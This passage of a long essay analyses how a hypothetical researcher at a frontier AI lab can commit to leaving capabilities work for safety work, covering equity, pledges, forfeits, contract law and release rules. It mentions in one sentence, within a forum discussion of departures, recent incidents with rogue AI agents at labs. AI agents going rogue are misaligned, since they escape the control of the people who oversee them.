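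Even after Ruth's shares vest, they may not be completely safe. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed this would cost him vested equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Ruth should read the terms of her shares while she can still turn down the job.

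A *lock-up*, which stops people from selling shares for a time after a company goes public, is a much weaker reason to stay. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares that she can't yet sell, so she gains nothing by staying until the lock-up ends.

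### What unvested shares do to resignations

*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied companies that gave *stock options*, rights to buy shares at a fixed price, to a large part of their staff. A large grant lowered the share of staff who left by about two percentage points a year until the options vested, typically after three years. If a fifth of employees would normally leave each year and half of all employees hold options, turnover among option holders falls by about a fifth. The effect appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This is a good sign that the options caused it, because employees give up little by leaving unvested options behind when prices have fallen.

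In the year after the options vested, more people left than usual, which undid 87% of the earlier reduction in departures. Over all four years, the options had almost no effect on how many people left. Aldatmaz and colleagues conclude that options mostly delay departures.

Data on individual employees show similar results. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that option holders were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, and that options had delayed their departures by three to five months. The pattern appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it was stronger when their options were worth more. If Ruth has six years left and her work is harmless, a five-month delay loses about 1% of her contribution under the formula for time caps.

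Executives seem to respond more strongly. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* examines 723 firms that abolished vesting periods because of a change in accounting rules. Their chief executives could then leave with 33% more of their options, and their rate of voluntary departure rose from 5% to 21%. Ruth isn't a chief executive, but the shares she has at stake are closer to an executive's than to an ordinary employee's.

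None of these studies covered AI labs, where grants are much larger and new ones may arrive before the old ones have vested. They do suggest that shares are more likely to delay Ruth's departure than to prevent it, provided she still wants to leave and there is a natural date to go. If the lab offers her a new grant in 2028, she could ask for cash instead, or write down beforehand that the grant won't change her leaving date.

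### Giving away the extra pay

If Ruth could earn $200,000 a year at a safety group, the lab pays her $1 million a year more, or about $83,000 a month. In the earlier calculation, this extra pay was worth 6 units a month and the safety work 10, so one unit is worth about $14,000. If she gave away all the extra pay and got no satisfaction from doing so, leaving would gain her 10 units a month instead of 4, and she needs only 5 to leave without delay.

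Removing the pay would also help in the earlier case where two years at the lab halve the value she puts on safety work. She would still gain 5 a month by leaving, which is just enough to make her leave at once.

One safety researcher promised friends, as a precaution, that he would give away any pay above what a less lucrative job would offer. He thought a frontier company's incentives would affect him less than they affect most people, but reflected that most people who take such jobs probably think the same about themselves.

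He found the frontier job much less attractive almost at once, although he had no offer and didn't know what it would pay. He lives well below his means and had not noticed that money was influencing him. Even afterwards, he could detect it only by comparing how he felt about the job with and without the promise. He now recommends the same promise to anyone whose aim in joining a frontier company is to reduce the risk of extinction. He would advise against it in most careers, where he sees nothing wrong with wanting more money, because it removes the incentive to earn.

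This is one man's report of his own feelings, and he may have expected the promise to affect him. But the change he reports contradicted how he saw himself, so his report is more credible than if he had confirmed that money never mattered to him. It is also relevant to the employee's view that shares account for only a tiny part of the bias at Anthropic, since people may not notice how much pay attracts them until they imagine the job without it.

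The promise affected his decision about whether to take a job, before he had the money. Ruth would have to keep such a promise every month as her salary arrives, and she could weaken it without openly breaking it. After two years at a frontier lab, she could probably earn $500,000 at an ordinary technology company, and she might start to calculate her surplus from that figure. In 2027, she should fix the amount she keeps at $200,000 plus inflation. She should save the first year's expenses before making any donations, because she may be unable to afford to leave if she has given everything away.

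### Burning the money

If Ruth gives the money to a cause she loves, she may want to keep earning it. In a discussion of pledges for lab employees, one participant argued that donating to organisations you believe in gives you a motive to stay and do whatever the company asks. He thought that only a promise to give nearly everything above about $100,000 a year to a random, ineffective charity would make it much easier to resist pressure from inside the company.

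He was objecting to a suggestion that lab employees offset the harm of their work by funding AI safety. Others objected for different reasons. One wrote that some harms can't be measured in dollars. Another pointed out that someone who works at a lab for the sake of safety and gives her salary to safety groups relies on the same judgement twice, so if she is wrong about what helps, the donations won't make up for her job. Those who estimated a fair offset disagreed widely. One guessed about 100% of a salary on average, while another thought 10% from everybody might be good.

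Burning the money removes the motive to stay more completely than donating it, but it wastes a lot. Over two years Ruth would burn $2 million, enough to pay ten people $200,000 each for a year of safety work. If she expects to do 20 years of equally useful safety work herself, burning the money makes sense only if it raises her chance of leaving by at least 50 percentage points. If such work will matter for less than ten more years, burning the money wouldn't be worth it even if it guaranteed that she left. This assumes that money can buy safety work of the same quality. If safety groups have plenty of money but can't find good people, burning it would sacrifice much less safety work.

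Ruth could avoid most of the waste by having a friend choose effective charities and never tell her which. She would know the money was doing some good, but she would get no thanks, invitations or annual reports, and couldn't think of a particular project as hers.

### Why Carlsmith took the shares

After the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was moving to Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The reader thought that anyone whose work might reveal that a model was unsafe should first make sure that saying so wouldn't cost them a fortune.

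Carlsmith agreed that shares created a real conflict of interest. They might bias his judgement, and even with perfect judgement, what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He accepted that refusing the shares would remove much of the problem, though he might still hesitate to put a cash salary at risk by annoying people. But he valued the money for donations, his security and freedom, his own projects, and helping his family or perhaps raising children. He decided to take the shares for now, give them up later if his view or role changed, and keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends.

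He also worried that his refusal might encourage a rule that safety staff should turn down shares. If capabilities staff kept theirs, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs in the same company, and some good researchers would choose capabilities. A company could prevent this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. This argument doesn't apply to Ruth, because her refusal would make capabilities work less attractive.

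Other readers disagreed about how refusal would look. One thought that Carlsmith, in particular, might some day need to show that he had no financial interest. Another replied that colleagues, at least, find a warning more credible when it would cost the speaker money, because they hold the same shares and can see that he is in the same position. This reader added that outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest, so a speaker is more credible to them if he has no shares.

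Carlsmith's plan would have a weakness if Ruth copied it, because she would make the decision when she already had the money. He acknowledged that the conflict of interest begins before any shares vest, since he would get them by staying. Ruth can turn down the grant in January 2027, before she has owned any of it. If she waited two years, she would be giving up $1.6 million that she had begun to think of as hers.

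### Pledged shares and the match

Anthropic encourages employees to donate shares by matching their pledges. Canelakes reports that about half of its staff take part, and that the company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. One employee says longer-serving staff can have up to half of their equity matched, and newer staff up to a quarter. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of shares, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion.

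Some of these pledges are legally binding. The same employee has made a binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, the most that his match covers. The promise by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity is much less binding, and the company's share prospectus calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A binding pledge prevents an employee from withdrawing the donation, but it doesn't commit her to leaving, and the match may give her a new reason to stay.

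The strength of that reason depends on how much Ruth cares about the charity. The table shows her monthly benefit from leaving if she gives away all her extra pay and the company matches all of it. She will leave without delay only if that benefit is at least 5.

| What a dollar to charity is worth to her, compared with a dollar for herself | No match | One for one | Three for one |
|---|---|---|---|
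| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 cents | 8.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 50 cents | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| A dollar | 4 | −2 | −14 |

If she values a charity's dollar half as much as her own, donating the money without a match makes her more willing to leave. With a three-for-one match, donating it makes her want to stay, because each month at the lab does so much good. The table exaggerates this effect, since a new employee could have only a quarter of her shares matched, and none of her salary. But the pattern should worry people who care a great deal about charity, because the more they value it, the more reason the match gives them to stay. Such people are likely to be common among those who fear AI.

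Whether Ruth's pledge gives her a reason to stay depends on its timing. Shares she has already earned and donated don't, because her charities keep them if she resigns. But if resigning means losing pledged shares that haven't vested, along with the match on them, her charities lose that money. Under a three-for-one match, resigning with $500,000 of pledged but unvested shares would cost them $2 million. Many donors use *donor-advised funds*, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. If her fund still holds the lab's shares, she has a reason to want the lab to prosper even after she leaves. She would do better to pledge only vested shares and have the fund sell them as soon as it is allowed to.

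### How large a stake has to be

A *stake* is money or another good that a person forfeits if she breaks her commitment. While Ruth was only procrastinating, a month's delay seemed to gain her 0.8 units, so a forfeit of 0.8 units, about $11,000, is enough to stop her if she has to pay it immediately. If she could pay a month later, the forfeit would have to be 1 unit, because she weights future costs by 0.8.

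Now suppose she has changed her mind so far that leaving would bring her −4 a month. She might value safety work at 2 instead of 10 and the pay still at 6. With 24 months ahead of her and the same immediate cost of 20, leaving is then worth

0.8 × (−4) × 24 − 20 = −96.8,

so only a forfeit of at least 96.8 units would get her to go. That is 121 times as much as before, or more than $1.3 million. The $50,000 that she thought of giving a friend comes to 3.6 units. It would easily stop her from procrastinating and would have no chance against a real change of mind.

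A single forfeit stops deterring Ruth once she has paid it. If she stays past 31 January for any reason, nothing will stop her from delaying again in March. A smaller forfeit for each month she stays avoids this. If leaving brings her −4 a month, waiting one more month seems to gain her 3.2 from the job and 4 from postponing the loss from leaving. A monthly forfeit of 7.2 units, or $100,000, would cancel that gain. Someone would have to hold $2.4 million to cover all 24 months, but if Ruth had a good reason to stay two more months, she would lose only $200,000.

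Few people have such sums at 27, but Ruth's shares could supply them. As each instalment vests, she could pass it to a lawyer who returns everything if she leaves on time and otherwise gives it to a cause she dislikes. By January 2029 the lawyer would hold $1.6 million, more than the single forfeit requires. Tax would reduce this, but it would also reduce the extra pay that tempts her to stay. If the lab's rules forbid her to transfer shares, she would have to sell them first and hand over the proceeds. The plan fails if she stops the transfers in 2028, though her advisers would see that months before her leaving date.

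Ruth is likely to choose too small a stake if she underestimates her present bias. Suppose leaving costs 24 units, not 20, and she expects to weight the future by 0.84 when the real figure is 0.8. She expects a month's delay to seem 0.48 units better than leaving on time, so she stakes 0.5. When the day comes, delaying seems 1.6 units better. She stays and loses the stake, which leaves her worse off than if she had never made the commitment.

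### Experiments with commitment contracts

In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income bank customers in the Philippines an account in which they promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. About a quarter accepted. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of those who opened the account broke their promise and paid the penalty. John thinks they probably chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. People who seemed fully aware of their lack of self-control were less likely to open the account, perhaps because they could see it was too weak to keep them saving.

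An earlier experiment in the Philippines had gone better. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 bank customers an account that locked their money until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was the restriction. Of those offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone picked to receive the offer, including people who declined, than in a comparison group.

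These customers couldn't lose money by failing to save, since the account only kept them from spending what they had deposited. The account is therefore a better model for locking up Ruth's savings than for a forfeit. A year's expenses locked up until she resigns would help her, but she could leave the money there and stay at the lab.

Giving up smoking is closer to her problem, because it means stopping something that is rewarding every day. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a forfeit for Filipino smokers in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who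 didn't, and the difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

Because most people refused the contract, an average effect of three points across everyone implies an effect of around 30 points among those who signed. About two thirds of them still failed the test and lost their money. Most had deposited the equivalent of a few dollars at a time, and we can't tell how many would have signed, or stopped smoking, with a year's pay at risk.

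*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), an American study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, compared forfeits directly with rewards. The researchers offered some smokers about $800 if they stopped for six months. They asked others to deposit $150, which they would get back with another $650 if they succeeded. Of those offered the plain reward, 90% accepted, compared with 14% of those asked for a deposit. More people stopped smoking with the reward, 16% against 10%, because so many had refused the deposit. But among people who would accept either scheme, the researchers estimated that the success rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit.

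A stake can therefore be powerful for someone who agrees to it, but the large majority don't agree. Stakes suit Ruth, who is choosing a device for herself, better than they suit a charity that wants hundreds of lab researchers to adopt one.

Her willingness to sign is not good evidence that she knows what she needs. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered contracts to 1,248 members of a gym. The contracts paid them only if they went often enough, though they could have had the same money unconditionally. Many accepted, and they exercised more. The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if people went *less* than a certain amount. Hardly anyone needs help going less, yet about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

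Whether people accepted a contract had little to do with how present-biased they were or thought they were. Demand for the contracts fell among participants who were told how much people overestimate their own attendance. Many seem to have signed because they misjudged the offer or were too sure they would succeed. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts increased exercise but made people worse off overall, and that paying them for each visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently.

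Ruth should look for evidence that she puts things off before she stakes any money. If she handed in her thesis a year late and took eight months to leave her last flat, she has reason to stake a lot. If she usually does what she plans, she mainly risks losing the money through an accident, such as an illness in January 2029.

Paying a forfeit can also make people feel they have settled the matter. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six and didn't fall when the fine was abolished. Parents who had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting now seemed to be buying extra time. A well-paid researcher might likewise send $11,000 to a cause she dislikes, decide she has done what she promised, and stay with a clear conscience.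 That would be harder than if the money went to a cause she approved of, but still possible.

### Paying for training with later service

Medicine has the longest experience with contracts that commit people to a later, worse-paid job. Governments pay for students' training or repay their loans, and in return the students agree to work for some years where doctors are scarce. *Financial Incentives for Return of Service in Underserved Areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of such schemes, most of them American, and found that on average about 71% of participants completed the service they owed.

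Completion rates varied widely by type of contract. Donald Pathman and colleagues compared state schemes in the United States in *Outcomes of States' Scholarship, Loan Repayment, and Related Programs for Physicians* (2004). Around 93% of doctors completed their service in schemes that signed them up during or after their specialist training. The figure was about 67% for scholarships that students accepted years earlier, and about 45% for loans that students could either work off or repay. Most of the other borrowers bought themselves out.

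One reason is probably that people who sign late know what they are agreeing to. A doctor who has finished her training and chosen a town is much less likely to change her mind than a student of 22 who doesn't yet know her speciality or whom she will marry. The late schemes also attract people who wanted such a job anyway. Ruth is in the student's position when she joins the lab. An agreement she signs with a safety group in the summer of 2028 is more likely to last, but by then she may not want to sign it.

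The price of buying oneself out of a contract also matters. Scholars who break their contract with the National Health Service Corps, a US government scheme, owe three times what it spent on them, plus interest. Jichi Medical University in Japan charges no tuition to students who promise about nine years of work, mostly in their home region, and those who withdraw must repay the costs with interest in one payment. *A Contract-Based Training System for Rural Physicians* (Matsumoto et al., 2008) found that more than nine in ten graduates had completed the contract. But the students come from the regions they will serve, so the money may not be the main reason they complete it.

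Doctors who had taken part in these schemes were more likely than other doctors to be working in underserved areas years later, though often not where they started. Bärnighausen and Bloom warn that none of the studies could rule out that the schemes had simply recruited people already inclined to do such work.

A randomised experiment at New York University's law school, described in Erica Field's *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (2009), avoids that problem. The school wanted more graduates to take public-interest jobs, and it divided applicants for a special aid scheme into two groups by lottery. One group borrowed for their tuition, and the school would repay the loans if they took low-paid public-interest work. The other group paid reduced tuition from the start, but owed the school the difference if they took a well-paid job instead. The two offers were worth the same whatever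 career a student chose.

Students with reduced tuition were about a third more likely, or somewhat more, to start out in public-interest law. When the school told applicants the lottery result in advance, those with reduced tuition were also twice as likely to enroll. Field's explanation is that people dislike being in debt, beyond what it costs them. A graduate with large loans may feel she has to earn a high salary, even if someone has promised to repay the loans, while a graduate without loans would take on debt by joining a firm.

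This suggests two contracts a funder could offer Ruth. The funder could promise her $300,000 when she starts safety work in February 2029, or pay her the same sum in January 2027 and ask for it back if she doesn't start. Field's result favours paying first, but the law students had modest incomes and years of debt ahead, whereas Ruth could repay $300,000 from a few months' pay. The sum is worth about 22 units, which is more than enough to stop her procrastinating but less than a quarter of what it would take to get her to leave if leaving brought her −4 a month. A funder might also reasonably prefer to spend the money on someone already doing safety work.

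### What a court will enforce

No contract can make Ruth do safety work against her will. American and English courts don't order people to perform personal services, partly because forced work is close to servitude and partly because a judge can't check whether someone is trying. They have sometimes forbidden a person to work for a rival during her contract. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court stopped the singer Johanna Wagner from performing at another theatre, though it couldn't make her sing at the one that had engaged her. A similar order to keep Ruth off the training team is unlikely in California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, because state law voids nearly any contract that restrains someone from a lawful occupation.

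A court is more likely to make her pay. If a funder gave her $300,000 for two years of service that she never started, it would have a good claim to get the money back. It would have more trouble collecting three times as much. American courts treat an agreed sum as a penalty, and refuse to enforce it, if it is unreasonably large compared with the loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that would receive it. The National Health Service Corps can triple its claim because a statute allows it.

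California has also restricted contracts that require workers to pay their employer if they leave. The law covers agreements made since January 2026 and has exceptions, including one for some signing bonuses with prorated repayment if the employee leaves within two years. A California safety group that pays Ruth in advance and then employs her would need to draft its terms carefully.

Ruth's promises to her friends have hardly any legal force, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and her friends give nothing in return. If she has only promised to pay $1.3 million if she stays, she can refuse, and a court would probably not make her pay. If her lawyer already holds the money, she would have to go to court to stop the transfer. A judge might agree with her, particularly if the instructions required the lawyer to transfer the money even after a serious illness or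 a change in the law. The instructions should therefore list the cases in which the lawyer returns the money even though she has stayed.

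## When a later change of mind should overrule the commitment

In January 2029 Ruth will know much more about AI labs than she did when she made her plan in 2027. She had never worked at a frontier lab then, and had to guess how much she would learn, how much harm she would do and which safety jobs would be open. Her leaving date, her advisers and her forfeit all favour the judgement she made when she knew less, which protects her if she has drifted but could push her into a mistake if she has learned something important.

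### News that should change the plan

Some news is easy to handle because other people can check it. Suppose a safety team at Ruth's own lab offers her a post. Taking it would keep her promise to end capabilities work, as long as the team's main aim is to reduce risk. If the post starts in late March, she can wait for it, because under the formula for time caps, overstaying by two months reduces her contribution by about 0.01 units out of 8. But she needs a signed transfer with a start date, because a manager can keep hinting at a safety post for years.

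Her lab may also turn out to be more careful than she expected. She should then lower *h*, her yearly harm in that formula, which makes her optimal stay longer. But much of the harm may remain. Even if the lab tests its models more thoroughly, the field still speeds up when competitors copy the training methods she helped develop.

Safety groups may come to need different skills. Suppose they start training large models themselves, and each year at the lab improves Ruth's later work twice as much as she assumed. If she has six years left and her lab work does no harm, the best length for her stay rises only from two years to two and a half. If safety groups instead need people who can draft regulation, she has a reason to leave early, because the training team won't teach her to do that.

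A change of mind is hardest to judge when nobody else can check it. Ruth may conclude, for good reasons, that AI is less dangerous than she feared, or that she does more good on the training team than she would elsewhere. But someone who had merely drifted would sincerely tell her friends the same thing.

### Whether departures make labs less careful

Ruth will probably hear that labs become more reckless when worried people leave. In an online discussion of the OpenAI researcher's pledge, one participant argued that a lab barely slows down when a worried researcher quits, because the replacement is only slightly less competent, but that the new person is much less aware of the risks. If large numbers had quit earlier, this participant thought, the recent incidents with rogue AI agents would have happened roughly a year later, at labs less willing to disclose them or to support a pause. The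 participant guessed that shaming researchers into leaving would slow progress by 1% and lower the field's awareness of risk by 10%.

Someone else replied that this leaves out what people do after they quit. They can put the same effort into criticising the lab or organising against it, and whether that works better than staying depends on how far the lab has already gone wrong. This person thought Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, did more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying.

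Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "increasingly marginalized" there. He saw no turning back after November 2023, when three directors who shared his concerns lost their seats in the struggle over Sam Altman. If he was right, he had little influence left to lose by leaving. After he left, OpenAI promised not to take back vested shares, which also made it cheaper for the next person to leave and speak freely.

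OpenAI's history can also support the case for staying. Nolan (2025) reports Kokotajlo's claim that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024. One observer worried that the people who could have raised concerns would be gone when the most dangerous systems arrived. We can't know how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a more visible effect. His post about it soon had more than 115 million views, according to Mills. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts Coxon, who left the industry, with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger stayed, but he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

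Other staff who stayed seem to have become more outspoken. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic employees welcomed the public debate in an internal chat. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their fears in public, and some AI employees pressed executives to pause development. We would expect the opposite if each departure simply left a lab less aware of risk. But Coxon's resignation was not the only cause, because the chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown in the same days. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that those calls drew further attention to the risk.

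Coxon's warning was also more convincing because people still at Anthropic endorsed it, which Nolan presents as the difference from earlier resignations. If every worried employee had already left, nobody inside could have endorsed it. One person's public exit may therefore do a lot of good while a mass exit does harm.

Ruth's exit would probably be quiet, so Kokotajlo's example doesn't help her much. But she knew in 2027 that labs might be worse off without worried people, and she should have allowed for that when she chose her date. That risk is a reason to change the date only if she has more influence than she expected. She can check by listing the decisions her team made differently because she objected. If the list is empty after two years, the lab probably won't be less careful without her.

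### Commitment and flexibility in a model of saving

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how much freedom a person should leave herself when she expects both temptation and useful news. In their model, she divides a fixed sum between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Just before choosing, she learns how much she needs the money now. This need is a number θ, which averages 1 and which nobody else can observe. She then chooses *c* and *k* to maximise

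θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*),

where *U* and *W* measure the benefits of spending and saving, and β is below 1 if she is present-biased. Her earlier self wanted her to maximise θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). The two selves agree about the need and disagree only about β. The earlier self can't make the choice, but can remove options beforehand, for instance by locking up part of the money.

The earlier self should remove every option but one if there will be no news, and leave them all open if there will be no bias. Amador and colleagues prove that when there is both news and bias, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. For many patterns of need, this is the only restriction required, and the person should be free to save as much as she likes above the minimum.

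Dividing the later self's formula by β shows why. She ranks her options exactly as an unbiased person with a need of θ/β would. If β is 0.8, someone with a need of 1 asks for as much as a need of 1.25 would justify. If needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and are all equally likely, anyone with a need above 1.2 asks for more than even the greatest real need could justify, so the earlier self loses nothing by refusing.

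The best minimum is stricter than that. With these numbers, it restricts everyone whose need is above 1, half of all people, and lets them spend what would be right for a need of 1.25, the average in that group. It is therefore too tight for some of them and too loose for others. If β is 0.9, the best minimum restricts only about 27% of people.

In Ruth's case, years on the training team are like spending, years left for safety work are like saving, and her private reasons for staying are like the need to spend. A minimum level of saving becomes a latest date for leaving, and she is free to leave earlier. She doesn't need a rule against leaving early, as long as her bias always pulls her towards staying. Amador and colleagues don't discuss careers, but they apply the result to caps on government spending and to minimum-schooling laws.

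The model also shows that a simple date isn't enough when an outsider can verify the person's need, because she could then write the exceptions into the arrangement with no trade-off. Ruth should therefore list in advance every exception that a stranger could check, such as a signed transfer to a safety team.

A minimum alone is also not the best arrangement if high needs are much rarer than slightly lower ones. With β at 0.8, it is best only if the number of people at each level of need falls by no more than about 6% for every 1% rise in need, over the range where people choose freely. Reasons for staying at a lab could well break this condition, since most people may have weak reasons and a few have very strong ones. In an example with three levels of need, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement can include an option that wastes some of the money, so that people with less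 need don't choose it. Ruth could copy this by committing to pay for any extension.

In the model, the later self knows her true need. But Ruth may not know whether she has found a good reason to stay or has drifted, so she may need someone else to judge.

### A hundred people due to leave

Suppose 100 people in Ruth's position reach their leaving dates. Twenty have gained good reasons to stay, and 40 have drifted and feel that they have good reasons. The other 40 haven't changed their minds and will leave on time. The numbers are invented because the available counts of value drift are too rough to use.

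Under a strict rule, everyone leaves, including the 20 who should have stayed, while under free choice the 40 drifters stay when they should have left. If a reviewer hears each person's case and releases 80% of those with good reasons and 30% of the drifters from the commitment, four people leave wrongly and 12 stay wrongly. The table also includes a poor reviewer, who releases 60% of those with good reasons and 50% of the drifters.

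| Rule | Wrong exits | Wrong stays | Total cost if both errors are equally bad | If a wrong stay is twice as bad | If a wrong exit is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Free choice | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Good reviewer | 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 52 |
| Poor reviewer | 8 | 20 | 28 | 48 | 100 |

When the two errors are equally bad, the good reviewer does best, but only by a small margin. Of the 28 people this reviewer releases, 12 have drifted. Because drifters outnumber people with good reasons by two to one, a reviewer must release people with good reasons at more than twice the rate of drifters to improve on the strict rule. The strict rule does better than the good reviewer once a wrong stay is more than a third worse than a wrong exit. Free choice is best only if a wrong exit is more than seven times as bad as a wrong stay. Someone might believe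 this if they think labs become far more dangerous when careful people leave.

The harm from wrongly staying depends on how long the release lasts. Suppose again that safety work will matter for six years from the day each person joined the lab. The best stay is two years for most people, but three for the 20 with good reasons, perhaps because they really make the lab more careful. If one of those 20 leaves after two years, her contribution falls by 0.5 units. A drifter who stays a year too long also loses 0.5 units, but one who never leaves loses all 8. The next table adds up the losses for all 100 people.

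| Rule | Release for three months | Release for a year | Release with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Free choice | 6.9 | 20 | 320 |
| Good reviewer | 6.9 | 8 | 98 |

Even a good reviewer does far more damage than the strict rule if releases from the commitment have no end date. When releases last three months, the reviewer makes no difference, because a drifter who overstays by three months loses only about 0.03 units. A firm time limit can therefore replace good judgement about who deserves a release, but only if people leave when it expires.

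### Release rules and their costs

Ruth's letter to her advisers already calls for written reasons and both advisers' consent, and it allows one delay of at most three months. It should also include a waiting period and a rule for what happens if she wants to give up the plan altogether.

Her written reasons should explain what has changed since January 2027, how she knows, and why it would have convinced her then. Writing them takes a weekend, but some of what she has learned may be hard to put into words. After two years she may have a good sense of which managers keep their word, and she could be right without being able to prove it. Her best evidence may also be confidential. The rule also favours people who argue well, and people who have drifted may argue well too.

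For the waiting period, she could agree to make any request for a delay at the meeting on 7 October 2028 and get her answer at the one on 6 January. In October, leaving is still three months away, so if she is only prone to procrastinate, she won't yet want a delay. If she has drifted, she will ask, but her advisers will have time to check what she tells them. She has to keep applying for jobs in the meantime, or the wait will turn into an extension. Important news may still arrive in November, so her list of exceptions that a stranger could check should apply until the leaving date.

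The value of outside consent depends on the advisers' judgment. If Ruth's two advisers judge independently and each do as well as the good reviewer, requiring both to consent would produce about seven wrong exits and four wrong stays among the 100 people. If one adviser's consent were enough, there would be about one wrong exit and 20 wrong stays. In practice they will hear the same arguments from the same friend, so a second adviser helps less than these figures suggest. They should at least write down their answers before they talk to each other. An adviser who promises to refuse whatever happens, as Parfit's Russian asked of his wife, is applying the strict rule.

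Allowing only one extension is hardest on someone with a good reason to stay longer. If Ruth should stay another year but gets only three months, she still loses 0.28 of the 0.5 units she would have lost by leaving on time. The extension also gives her manager three more months to make her an offer.

She may want a permanent release because she no longer believes that AI is very dangerous, or that her work makes it more so. Three months won't settle either question. She could agree to leave on time anyway, spend six months away from the labs, and go back if she still thinks the same. Like Zarkesh, she might recognize her own motivated reasoning only after leaving. After two years on a frontier training team, she could probably get another lab job, but if her views have drifted and she stays, she may never notice the mistake. If she still holds her new view after six months, she will have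 been right but lost her unvested shares and perhaps her place on the team.
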